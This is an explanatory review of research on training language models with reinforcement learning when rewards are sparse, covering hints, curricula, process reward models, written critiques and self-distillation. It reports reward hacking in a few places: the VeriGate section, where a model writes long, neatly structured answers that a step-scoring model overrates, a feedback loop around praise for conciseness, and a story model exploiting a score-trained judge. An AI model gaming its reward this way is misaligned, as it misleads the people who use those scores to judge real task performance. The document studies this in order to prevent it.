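A model that never solves a problem can learn to solve it by first earning rewards on something closely related, such as an easier problem or the same problem with a hint. Scores for individual steps are less reliable, because some are zero whenever every attempt fails and others come from a model that can be wrong.

### A task the model never solves

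Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a puzzle that it never solved. The prompt lists the connections of a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of length ten leading out from a central node. The model has to write the path from the centre to the end of one particular branch. They compared four methods:

- Dr. GRPO rewards only the final answer.
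- VinePPO scores each step by having the model complete the attempt several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. If one of three completions succeeds before the step and two of three after it, the step earns +1/3.
- Progress rewards use the same kind of comparison, but a second model, the *prover*, writes the completions.
- Best-of-N training rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage varied attempts.

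All four methods ended with a success rate of zero. VinePPO's step scores are differences between success rates, so they are all zero when no completion succeeds. Best-of-N training gives failed attempts very large negative weights when failure is nearly certain, and on a medium-sized version of the puzzle this made the model repeat the same characters. On a small version with three branches of length three, the model started with a success rate of about 20% and learned to solve the puzzle with all four methods.

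Progress rewards failed even with a capable prover. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that solved the full-sized puzzle about 65% and 85% of the time, which gave 50 to 60% of steps a non-zero score. The model still never succeeded, and its responses often degenerated into repetition. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the model being trained, so steps that helped a prover did not help the model.

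Adding easier puzzles did work, but only when they exercised the right skill. A model trained with ordinary Dr. GRPO learned to solve the full-sized puzzles when half of its training puzzles had five branches of length five. When the easier puzzles had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When they had branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer without backtracking. Neither habit helped on the full-sized puzzles. Mixing all the sizes also worked, so developers may not need to know in advance which difficulty will help.

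The weaker prover had trained only on puzzles with five branches of length five, so most of the skill carried over without any reward on the full-sized task. This is good evidence that a model can learn a task on which it at first earns no reward, without a teacher, though it comes from one small model and one synthetic puzzle. Mathematics problems rarely come with a series of easier versions, and *POPE* found that unrelated easy problems can slow progress on hard ones.

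### Scores from a separate model

A *process reward model* is a network trained to score each step of a solution, so it can rank attempts even when they all fail. But if it scores bad steps too highly, training rewards them. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the product of the step scores as the only reward. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 14.2%, compared with 39.8% after ordinary GRPO. The step scores rose anyway, because the model learned to write long, neatly structured answers that the process reward model overrated. Raising the reward without doing the task better is called *reward hacking*.

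VeriGate uses step scores only when every attempt in a group fails. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the update is ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are right, the group has no effect.

When every attempt in a group fails, each step's reward is its own score plus the scores of all later steps in that attempt. The advantage is found by subtracting the average of these sums over all steps in the group, then dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose two failed attempts have step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, 0.2, 0.1. The sums are 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 for the first attempt and 1.2, 0.3, 0.1 for the second, which give advantages of +1.7, +0.3, −1.0 and +0.7, −0.7, −1.0. Training then makes the good second step more likely and the poor one less likely, although both attempts failed.

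These sums also favour early steps because more scores follow them. If three equally good steps each score 0.5, their sums are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, so the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if every sum in a group shifts or scales equally, which blocks one form of reward hacking. But the proof does not cover a stylistic trick that adds 0.1 to every step's score, because this adds more to early sums than to late ones.

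The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Final answer only (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's summed step scores, always | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

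Most of the benefit comes from restricting when the step scores apply. The paper reports average relative improvements over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. More than two thirds of the 12% comes from AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.7% to 10%, equivalent to solving one more problem. On the hardest training problems, correct answers stayed close to zero with both VeriGate and GRPO.

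### Hints and partial solutions

A hint makes the problem easier and leaves the reward unchanged. In one problem that Xia and colleagues' model failed on every attempt, a segment AB of length 1 slides along the x-axis. One line joins A to (0, 1), another joins B to (1, 2), and the task is to find the curve that their intersection traces. If A is at (a, 0), the lines meet at x = a + 2 and y = −2/a, so the curve is y = −2/(x − 2).

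SAGE, a method that Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, developed, would treat this problem as follows:

1. The model makes eight attempts without a hint. All fail, so every advantage is zero.
2. The same model reads a reference solution and writes a short plan, for example to express the intersection through a parameter and then eliminate it.
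3. The model makes eight new attempts with this hint in the prompt. If one succeeds, its advantage is +2.65 and that of each failure is −0.38, so the problem produces a gradient again.
4. If all eight fail, the model writes a more informative hint and tries again, up to a third level.

With a hint much like this one, the model trained by Xia and colleagues succeeded on about one attempt in eight. A longer hint that set up the coordinates and the equations of both lines raised this to three in eight. A hint can also be too strong, because the advantages are zero again if all eight attempts succeed. The next time the problem comes up, SAGE starts without a hint, so it uses fewer hints as the model improves.

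| Model | Average accuracy before training | GRPO | SAGE | Problems never solved during training, GRPO | Same, SAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8% | 21.9% | 23.9% | 40.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.3% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

SAGE's average gains over GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks were 2.0, 1.2 and 1.3 points. The model with the most unsolved problems gained the most, as expected if the hints help by restoring missing rewards. But each score comes from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen by accuracy on the test benchmarks, so differences of one point may be luck. SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO to train the Qwen2.5 model. A faster version, which sets the hint level from the previous pass over the data, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and beat it by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

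The source of the hint may also affect variety. SAGE kept entropy at about GRPO's level on the two Qwen models, while a method using hints from the much stronger GPT-5.2 had the lowest entropy of those compared. Liao and colleagues suggest that the stronger model's hints gave away too much, leaving the model being trained with less to explore.

A more direct kind of hint is a *solution prefix*, the first part of a reference solution. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured how the success rate (the expected value of a 0-or-1 reward) changes with longer prefixes. On hard MATH problems, it rose from 9.1% without a prefix to 79.0% with the full solution in the prompt, so about one attempt in five still failed.

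### Training with a hint, testing without one

SAGE's update makes a correct solution more likely when the prompt contains both the problem and the hint. Users will supply only the problem. Training is meant to help in that case too, but what the model learns with the hint may not carry over.

Suppose a model can either rely on a hint or work independently. Relying on a hint always succeeds when there is one and never when there isn't, while working independently succeeds 30% of the time in both cases. Training with hints rewards the model for always relying on them, so its success rate reaches 100% during training but falls to zero when the hints are removed.

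Two groups generated attempts with the hint but updated the model as if it had seen only the problem, and both got poor results. Liao and colleagues saw Qwen3-4B's average accuracy drop from 59.2% to 56.5%, and Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues saw rewards collapse during training. The update gives full credit to text that the model would rarely have written without the hint.

Off-Context GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution by

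probability of the token given the problem / probability given the problem and the hint

where the lower probability is the one at the time of sampling. If the hint raised a decisive token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, that token counts only a third as much.

The effect is clearest for whole responses. If the success rate is p without the hint and q with it, then on average the correction multiplies the credit for correct responses by p/q and the penalty for wrong ones by (1 − p)/(1 − q). At p = 0.1% and q = 50%, these factors are 0.002 and about 2. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues prove that the corrected update is, on average, the same as in training without hints.

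That guarantee also limits how much the method can help. On a problem the model almost never solves, the average update without hints is tiny, so a perfect correction would make the update less noisy but no larger on average. The implemented method corrects each token separately and applies clipping, so it only approximates a perfect correction and probably preserves more of the hint's effect.

They trained each model on MATH problems it had failed in all 64 attempts, and tested it on three other sets of mathematics problems. The table includes their own implementation of *POPE*, which trains with solution prefixes and makes no correction.

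| Qwen2.5 model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, POPE | Pass@1, Off-Context GRPO | Pass@16, GRPO | Pass@16, Off-Context GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.7% | 49.6% | 51.4% |
| 3 billion | 23.5% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.6% | 17.9% | 19.4% | 39.0% | 38.5% |

The correction improved pass@1 at every model size, but pass@16 rose only for the largest model. The two smaller models had one run each. On the hard training problems, the uncorrected method had the higher pass@1, at 6.8% versus 6.2% for the largest model and 6.1% versus 1.3% for the middle one. This is consistent with the theory, since the correction gives little credit to successes that depended on the hint.

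Another approach is to choose hints that the model will not depend on. Xia and colleagues define *hint reliance* as the log-probability of a correct solution with the hint minus its log-probability without it. If ρ is the average reliance of correct solutions, they prove that

success rate without the hint ≥ success rate with the hint · exp(−ρ)

If a model solves a problem 50% of the time with a hint, and its reliance on the hint (ρ) is 2, it must already solve the problem at least 6.8% of the time without the hint. The bound is weak for long solutions because reliance adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token solution has a ρ of 10, and the bound guarantees a success rate of only 0.002% without the hint.

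In practice, the method divides reliance by the solution's length and uses the result to train a second model that writes the hints. This model gets a higher reward when its hints produce mixed groups with low reliance, and its hints became shorter and more conceptual. After training, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 24.6% and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.2%, compared with 23.9% and 42.3% with SAGE. Without the reliance term, the scores were 23.7% and 42.7%, so most of the improvement over SAGE came from that term. Each step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as with GRPO.

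### Teaching near the limit of the model's ability

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines a small amount of teaching with reinforcement learning. The model first attempts each training problem 256 times to identify those it solves rarely or never. A teacher model then writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the model learns to imitate those solutions. Finally, GRPO trains the model on a mix of hard problems and enough solvable ones to produce rewards. The cycle runs three times.

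The table gives averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

| Model | Pass@1: before / GRPO / curriculum | Pass@256: before / GRPO / curriculum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.7 / 26.6 / 30.1% | 65.1 / 66.3 / 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 / 8.0 / 26.5% | 53.6 / 48.6 / 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 / 19.8 / 13.7% | 42.4 / 56.6 / 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.1 / 5.2 / 7.4% | 49.0 / 34.0 / 56.0% |
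| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.2 / 4.5 / 9.8% | 35.0 / 36.9 / 40.8% |

On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed on all 256 attempts, but failed 38 others that the starting models had solved.

The pass@1 results are less certain because the paper gives two sets of figures. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, the main table lists 67.0% for the curriculum, slightly above GRPO's 66.4%, but the appendix lists 60.4%. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is built for long reasoning, yet its pass@1 on AIME 2024 was zero before training, perhaps because a tight length limit cut off its answers. If so, the teacher may have helped partly by showing the model how to finish within the limit.

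### Exploration or the teacher's knowledge?

The higher pass@256 could come from better exploration or from what the teacher supplied. Distillation from a stronger model raises pass@k even at large k, as noted earlier, so imitating the teacher may explain much of the gain. Cai and colleagues don't report the two runs needed to separate these explanations, one with the teacher's solutions but no reinforcement learning and one with the same choice of problems but no teacher. A few dozen solutions cannot contain the methods for hundreds of test problems, but they could teach general habits, such as the halfway check and the brief look at an alternative approach that the teacher was instructed to include.

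Hints bring in outside knowledge too. SAGE's model writes its own hints, but it bases them on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Xia and colleagues took hints from a Qwen3 model that was much stronger at mathematics than the models it helped. In *MENTOR* (Yue, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter model diagnoses failed attempts and writes the hints. One example problem asks whether a certain kind of set exists. All four attempts wrongly answered "no", and after a hint, three of four new attempts answered "yes". On a yes-or-no question, though, a hint that makes the model doubt its first answer almost gives away the correct one.

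SAGE's results depend on more than outside knowledge. Liao and colleagues also trained their three models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions directly, and average accuracy fell below its starting level for all three, from 65.8% to 41.5% for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy rose when the same solutions were used as a source of hints for the models' own attempts. The models needed the outside solutions to reach their first successes on some problems, but they learned more from their own attempts than from copying. Only the graph puzzle shows a model going from no successes to regular ones without any outside solution.

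## How can a model learn from written criticism?

Unlike a hint, a critique comes after the model's attempt, so it can address the particular mistake the model made. In one training example from *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model had to choose 1,970 positive integers that add up to 2,007 and make the sum of their cubes as large as possible. It correctly chose one 38 and 1,969 ones, but then added 54,872 and 1,969 wrongly and answered 59,110. A pass/fail check gives this attempt a zero, the same score as a nonsensical answer. The judge, another language model, wrote that the approach was right, that the mistake was in the last addition, and that the total should be 56,841.

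Scores on a finer scale also leave out information. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* compares two candidate drug molecules with scores of 5.04 and 4.24. The score combines how strongly a molecule binds to its target protein with how suitable it is as a drug, so the two numbers show only which molecule to prefer. The lower-scoring molecule binds better because it contains a basic amine, a chemical group that attaches to the protein. A chemist who knows this can try adding the same group to the other molecule.

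### Where critiques come from

Compilers, test suites and agents' tools already produce written feedback, such as an error message or the input on which a program failed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which describes the training of a commercial coding model, gives the example of an agent calling a nonexistent tool. The agent receives a "Tool not found" error and carries on, and one bad call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore adds a short reminder of the available tools at that point in the text, and trains the model towards what it would have done with the reminder.

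Users also criticize answers, often without meaning to train the model. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks whether water is wet, requesting a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence, and replies "I said YES or NO only." Such messages are plentiful but hard to learn from. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that one message may mix a correction, a personal preference and a new request.

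Most experiments use a language model as the judge because it can criticize thousands of attempts cheaply. The written criticism often exists already, because many judge models write out their reasoning before they give a score, but the training system keeps only the score.

Early work mostly used critiques without changing the model's parameters. Self-Refine (2023) had a model revise its answer, and Reflexion (2023) had it keep written lessons for its next attempt. Other researchers trained models to imitate the revised answers. The 2026 survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* orders the training methods by how much of the critique they preserve, from the full text down to a single number.

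### Attempt, critique, revision

Song and colleagues call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback (RLTF). For each problem, training goes through four steps:

1. The model makes eight attempts.
2. The judge writes a critique of up to 200 words on each attempt, ending with whether it was correct.
3. If an attempt was wrong, the model sees the problem, the attempt and the critique, and writes a new solution. The prompt tells it not to mention the critique, so that the revision reads like a first attempt.
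4. An automatic check scores attempts and revisions. For creative writing, a judge model does this.

The aim is a better *first* attempt, because users will normally supply only the problem. (Compiler errors are an exception, since a model that can run code will still get them in use.)

Ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning is the obvious way to train on such exchanges. It maximizes the total reward of the attempt and the revision, but mainly improves the revisions. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three puzzles and on mathematics. In Knights and Knaves, the model must work out which of five people always lie. In Shortest Path, it looks for a route through a grid with obstacles, and in Binary Matrix, it computes each cell's distance to the nearest zero.

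| Task | First attempt, GRPO without critiques | First attempt, multi-turn GRPO | Revision, multi-turn GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.6% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 69.2% |

Training on a revision makes that revision more likely when the prompt contains the critique. The model can therefore earn more reward by getting better at following critiques, without getting better at solving the problem itself. It still learns to make first attempts only from rewards, as it would without critiques. The skill gained from revising carried over to first attempts on Binary Matrix, but not on the other three tasks.

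Shortest Path also shows how sparse rewards and lost variety can combine. The correct answer for a grid with no route is "infeasible", and Song and colleagues observed that under single-turn GRPO, the model ended up giving this answer for every grid. All eight attempts at any one grid then earn the same reward, so GRPO has no signal to move the model away from this answer. A critique can provide that signal. In an example from an RLTF run, the model answered "infeasible" for a solvable grid, the judge's critique noted that moving down from the second cell was allowed, and the revised answer gave the route.

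### Training on the revisions

RLTF's first method, *self-distillation*, takes a revision y₁ and makes it more likely as a response to the problem x₀ alone:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(y₁ | x₀)

The prompt in this formula contains neither the first attempt nor the critique. The model thus learns to produce straight away what it could previously write only after criticism. (A related method, SDPO, instead uses the feedback to judge each token of the original attempt.)

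The result depends heavily on the baseline in A. GRPO would normally use the average reward of the revisions, but then the model learns less from the critiques the better they work. If 95% of revisions are correct, for example, all eight are correct in about two thirds of groups (0.95⁸). Every reward in these groups equals the average, so they contribute nothing, even if the model still fails almost every time without a critique.

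Song and colleagues instead use the average reward of the *first attempts* as the baseline. If one of eight first attempts is correct and all eight revisions are correct, each revision gets an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. This advantage shrinks only as the first attempts improve.

When every first attempt fails, this baseline is zero. Correct revisions then get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones get 0, so the model only imitates the correct revisions. As first attempts begin to succeed, wrong revisions get a negative advantage. In experiments on Knights and Knaves and MATH-500, this baseline worked better than GRPO's usual one and better than *rejection sampling*, which only imitates correct revisions.

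A second choice is whether to correct for having the critique in the prompt, as Off-Context GRPO does for hints. The correction is an *importance weight*, which is the revision's probability given only the problem, divided by its probability given the problem, attempt and critique. This weight is a product of per-token ratios, so small differences compound over a long revision. On AIME 2024, the two log-probabilities of a token differed by 0.13 on average, but those of a whole revision differed by 142, a probability ratio of about 10⁶². Almost every revision would get a weight near zero, and the average over revisions would depend on rare ones with enormous weights.

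Song and colleagues also tried two versions that weight each token separately and clip the weights, but training became unstable. Dropping the weights gave the best results. Without them, the update no longer matches the true gradient for first attempts, but it is far less noisy. This result conflicts with the experiments on hints, where training without the correction lowered accuracy or made rewards collapse. The studies used different models and tasks, and no experiment has yet explained the difference.

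### Predicting the critique

The second method, *feedback modelling*, trains the model to predict what the judge will write. It adds a loss to ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning:

−log πθ(critique | problem, attempt)

This is supervised learning on the critique's tokens, and it needs no successful attempt. If all eight attempts fail, the judge still writes eight different critiques, each with perhaps a hundred or more tokens for the model to predict. To predict the comment that a certain move in the grid was allowed, the model has to work out which neighbouring cells are open, which it also has to do to find the route.

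Song and colleagues support this with a simplified mathematical analysis. If the model succeeds on a share ε of attempts, estimating even one component of the policy gradient takes on the order of 1/ε attempts, or about 1,000 at a success rate of 0.1%. The successes may also carry information about only a few directions in which the network's internal representation could change. Predicting critiques changes the representation in other directions as well, if the critiques are varied enough. The analysis assumes that all attempts come from the starting model. It proves that the representation changes, but only the experiments support the claim that this raises the reward.

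A model trained this way can also criticize its own answers at test time. Song and colleagues let it do so for up to five rounds on Knights and Knaves and MATH-500, and accuracy improved for a few rounds before levelling off.

### How much did critiques help?

The table compares first attempts after training. The judge was Qwen3-235B, a model with about 30 times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter learner.

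| Test (training problems) | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
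| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench stories (scale of 1–10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench (scale of 1–10) | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The gains are very large on puzzles and much smaller in mathematics, where the test problems differ more from the training problems. On AIME, they amount to less than one question out of thirty. Feedback modelling did better than self-distillation on puzzles and MATH-500, perhaps because critiques of logic and calculation are easier to predict, but it did worse on writing.

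Self-distillation performed clearly worse on both MATH-500 and Knights and Knaves when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct.

It is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from the criticism itself and how much from a stronger model's knowledge. The critique of the cubes problem contained the correct total, and the critique of the grid listed every cell on the route. A learner that copies such a critique into its revision and then trains on the revision is learning from something close to a worked solution. Training the learner on solutions written by the judge would be a useful comparison, but the study does not include it.

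A revision can also reach the right answer through poor reasoning. In a Knights and Knaves example, the judge rightly objected that the model had assumed what it needed to prove. The revision had fourteen steps, most of them remarks about how one might approach the puzzle, and stated the right answer without deriving it. A check of the final answer rewards this as much as a valid proof, and self-distillation would make the model more likely to produce such reasoning.

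### Critiques that the learner can use

A correct critique helps only if the model can act on it. Before training, critiques raised Llama's success rate on MATH-500 from 37.6% to 58.3%. But on Shortest Path and Binary Matrix, revisions succeeded 3.4% and 0.1% of the time, the same as first attempts. The model first had to learn how to use criticism of these puzzles.

*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan et al., 2026) trains the critic as well as the learner. Its method, Bi-NAC, rewards the critic when the learner's revision is correct, so the critic learns to write what helps this learner. On MATH-500, a small model scored 26.2% before training and 36.6% after GRPO. Adding critiques from an untrained critic raised this to 39.6%, and training the critic and learner together raised it to 46.6%. The two higher scores are for revisions made with a critic's help during the test,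 so they don't show that first attempts improved. The last 7 points may come from better critiques, a learner that uses them better, or both.

Combining critiques can also make them more useful. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, show the model all its failed attempts at a problem together with their critiques, since one attempt may have the right idea and another the right calculation. If every first attempt failed but a revision succeeds, their method, GOLF, replaces one failure in the original group with a successful revision, so the problem produces a gradient again.

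GOLF keeps the importance weight but softens it, replacing each token's ratio u with u/(u + 0.1). This gives the strongest push to tokens that the critiques made about ten times as likely. Tokens that were already likely or almost impossible without the critiques get a weaker push.

Huang and colleagues tested GOLF on open-ended chat and writing tasks, with a large Qwen3 model supplying scores and critiques. GOLF raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 54.0 to 69.3, while the best competing method reached 67.1. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GOLF reached 50.2 and the best competitor 40.9, but nearly half of this lead comes from one of the six measures, a win rate adjusted for response length. On this win rate, GOLF also trained faster, taking 80 steps to match the final score of a version of GRPO trained on scores alone.

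### Asking for praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, use critiques without a revision step. They place the critique *before* the problem and train the model to produce the response that earned it. The model learns which responses go with "correct and clear" and which go with "incoherent and incomplete". In use, the prompt begins with praise, and the model writes the kind of response that would deserve it. They call the result a *feedback-conditional policy*. After ideal training, it satisfies

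π(response | problem, praise) ∝ π₀(response | problem) · P(praise | problem, response)

where π₀ is the starting model. Suppose π₀ is right 30% of the time, and the critic praises 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 27% of all answers are right and praised, and 7% are wrong and praised, so a model that imitates praised answers is right 27/34, or 79%, of the time.

The formula has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with the log-probability of praise as the reward, so it also preserves the starting model's ratio between equally good responses. A response that the starting model almost never writes remains very rare. For the first stage of training, Luo and colleagues kept only problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so their experiments provide little evidence about problems it never solves.

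A second stage repeats the process with the model's own new responses. The model answers as if it had been praised, the critic comments on its answers, and the model trains on the actual comments. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% in the first stage and to 38.7% in the second. GRPO reached 38.4% using scores from the same critic, GPT-5-nano. Because the critic was the same, this is a fair test of whether written comments help more than scores, and in mathematics they made almost no difference.

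The model learned what the comments meant. After the first stage, it solved 68.5% of MATH-500 when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. Critiques in the casual style of ordinary users lowered average accuracy by only 2.5 points compared with critiques in a professional reviewer's style. However, praise for conciseness led the model to write shorter answers, which the critic praised for being concise, and further training shortened them again until learning became unstable. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length.

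### Improving a text without changing the model

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses critiques to improve a piece of text, such as a prompt, a program or the written formula of a molecule, without changing the model's parameters. A language model reads the current best version and all earlier comments, then proposes a new version. An evaluator compares the two, keeps the better one and explains the choice. The loop can run for a thousand rounds.

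The method was tested on designing molecules for six target proteins, and the molecules were scored the same way as the two drug candidates in the example. The table gives the average score of the best molecules each method found.

| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new version is better, no comments | 8.17 |
| Independent proposals without feedback | 8.13 |
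| Comments shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |
| REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for molecules | 8.90 |

Knowing only which version was better barely helped, while accurate comments added about 1.7 points. That put the average slightly above the best molecules in a database of 260,000 compounds (9.89). As with RLTF, the text also brought in outside knowledge, because the evaluator reported chemical properties and similar known compounds that REINVENT did not have.

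The same loop can improve a model's instructions. With Qwen3-8B on four language tasks, Feedback Descent averaged 62.4, compared with 51.1 for GRPO with the same number of rollouts. Song and colleagues got much weaker results when they used their own version of the method to write prompts for Llama. Accuracy on Knights and Knaves was 5.5%, no better than before, and MATH-500 rose only from 37.6% to 41.5%. But the LitBench score rose from 4.2 to 8.3, well above GRPO's 6.8. A prompt can probably describe the kind of story a judge likes, but it cannot give a model a logic skill it lacks. Their version ran for only five rounds on at most 200 examples, so these results may understate what the method can do.

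In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had Qwen3-8B write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised the stories' scores by 39 points out of 100, but required an impractical number of assessments. Even in this creative writing task, improving the prompt with the expert's comments achieved none of that gain. Ye and Benton then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to reproduce the expert's full written assessments. Reinforcement learning with this copy as the judge achieved about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments. When they trained the judge on the expert's scores alone, the story-writing model learned much sooner to write stories that the judge overrated.

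## How does self-distillation turn feedback into a judgement on every token?

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) lets a model learn from feedback without writing a revised answer. The model recomputes the probability of each token in its original attempt, this time with the feedback in its prompt. Training then raises the probability of tokens that the feedback made more likely and lowers the probability of those it made less likely. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, designed the method for settings such as programming, where a failed run already produces an error message.

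### Scoring the same attempt twice

One SDPO update has four steps:

1. The model, acting as the *student*, writes several attempts at a problem, usually eight.
2. The environment checks each attempt and returns feedback. For code, this might be an error type with a line number, or the program's output next to the expected output.
3. The same model, acting as the *self-teacher*, receives the problem and the feedback, followed by the student's attempt. It writes nothing new. It only computes the probability of every possible next token at each position in the attempt.
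4. The update moves the student's probabilities, computed without the feedback, towards the teacher's.

The teacher's prompt includes a successful attempt from the group as a sample solution, or the error message if no attempt succeeded. Scoring the attempt a second time adds little time because the model can process all its tokens at once, whereas it has to write new text one token at a time.

The loss is a reverse KL divergence, summed over the positions t of the attempt:

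loss = Σ KL( π(· | x, y<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y<t) )

Here x is the problem, f is the feedback, and y<t is the part of the attempt before position t. The update treats the teacher's probabilities as constants, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore feedback.

The gradient of this loss is a policy gradient with a new advantage, so developers can keep their GRPO software and replace one quantity:

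GRPO: A = reward of the attempt − average reward of the group

SDPO: A(v) = log( π(v | x, f, y<t) / π(v | x, y<t) )

GRPO assigns one advantage to each attempt (here without division by the standard deviation), whereas SDPO assigns one to every possible next token v at each position, not only to the token the model sampled.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B answers with `range(1, n + 1)`, which is correct because Python leaves out the upper limit of a range. The feedback is "Don't include n." The code should now read `range(1, n)`, with a closing bracket after the "n" instead of a plus sign. The feedback doesn't contain this corrected code, but when the model scores its answer again, the probabilities of most tokens barely change, and the large changes are at the end of the range.

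With made-up probabilities for the token after "n", the advantages would be:

| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | SDPO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plus sign | 95% | 10% | −2.25 |
| closing bracket | 4% | 85% | +3.06 |
| anything else | 1% | 5% | +1.61 |

If two of eight attempts had been correct, GRPO would give this failed attempt −0.25 on every token, including the function's name.

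SDPO can therefore raise the probability of a token that the model did not sample. But the update changes each token's logit in proportion to the student's own probability for that token, π(v), times the difference between the token's advantage and the average advantage. This product is −0.24 for the plus sign and +0.20 for the bracket. If the student had given the bracket a probability of 0.01% instead of 4%, the product would have been only about +0.001. The student is therefore slow to learn a correction to which it initially gives almost no probability.

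The same loss includes an entropy bonus, because minus the reverse KL equals the average log-probability that the teacher gives to the student's tokens, plus the student's entropy. The loss therefore doesn't push the student to become less varied than its teacher. But the teacher may itself have become less varied, because its prompt contains one particular solution. When an attempt succeeds, that same attempt is the sample solution in the prompt, so the teacher should give exactly those tokens very high probability.

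### Stabilizing the teacher

Because the teacher is the model itself, it changes as the student learns, and errors can reinforce themselves. When Hübotter and colleagues used the current model as the teacher without any safeguard, training eventually diverged, and accuracy on their programming test never exceeded 36.1%. Freezing the teacher at its initial parameters raised the best accuracy to 48.8%. Updating it slowly, as a moving average of the student's parameters, gave 49.3%:

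θ(teacher) ← 0.99 · θ(teacher) + 0.01 · θ(student)

After 80 such updates, the initial parameters still make up 45% of the teacher. Mixing the log-probabilities of the initial and current teachers in the same proportions gave 50.6%. These three results are close together, given standard errors of up to 0.9 points, so most of the benefit comes from preventing the teacher from changing quickly.

Another safeguard replaces the reverse KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares student and teacher with the average M of their two distributions:

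JS = ½ KL(student‖M) + ½ KL(teacher‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds 0.69 nats, so a few positions of extreme disagreement cannot dominate the update. In the earlier example, where the student is nearly certain and the teacher is evenly split, it is 0.19 nats, well below the KL divergence in either direction.

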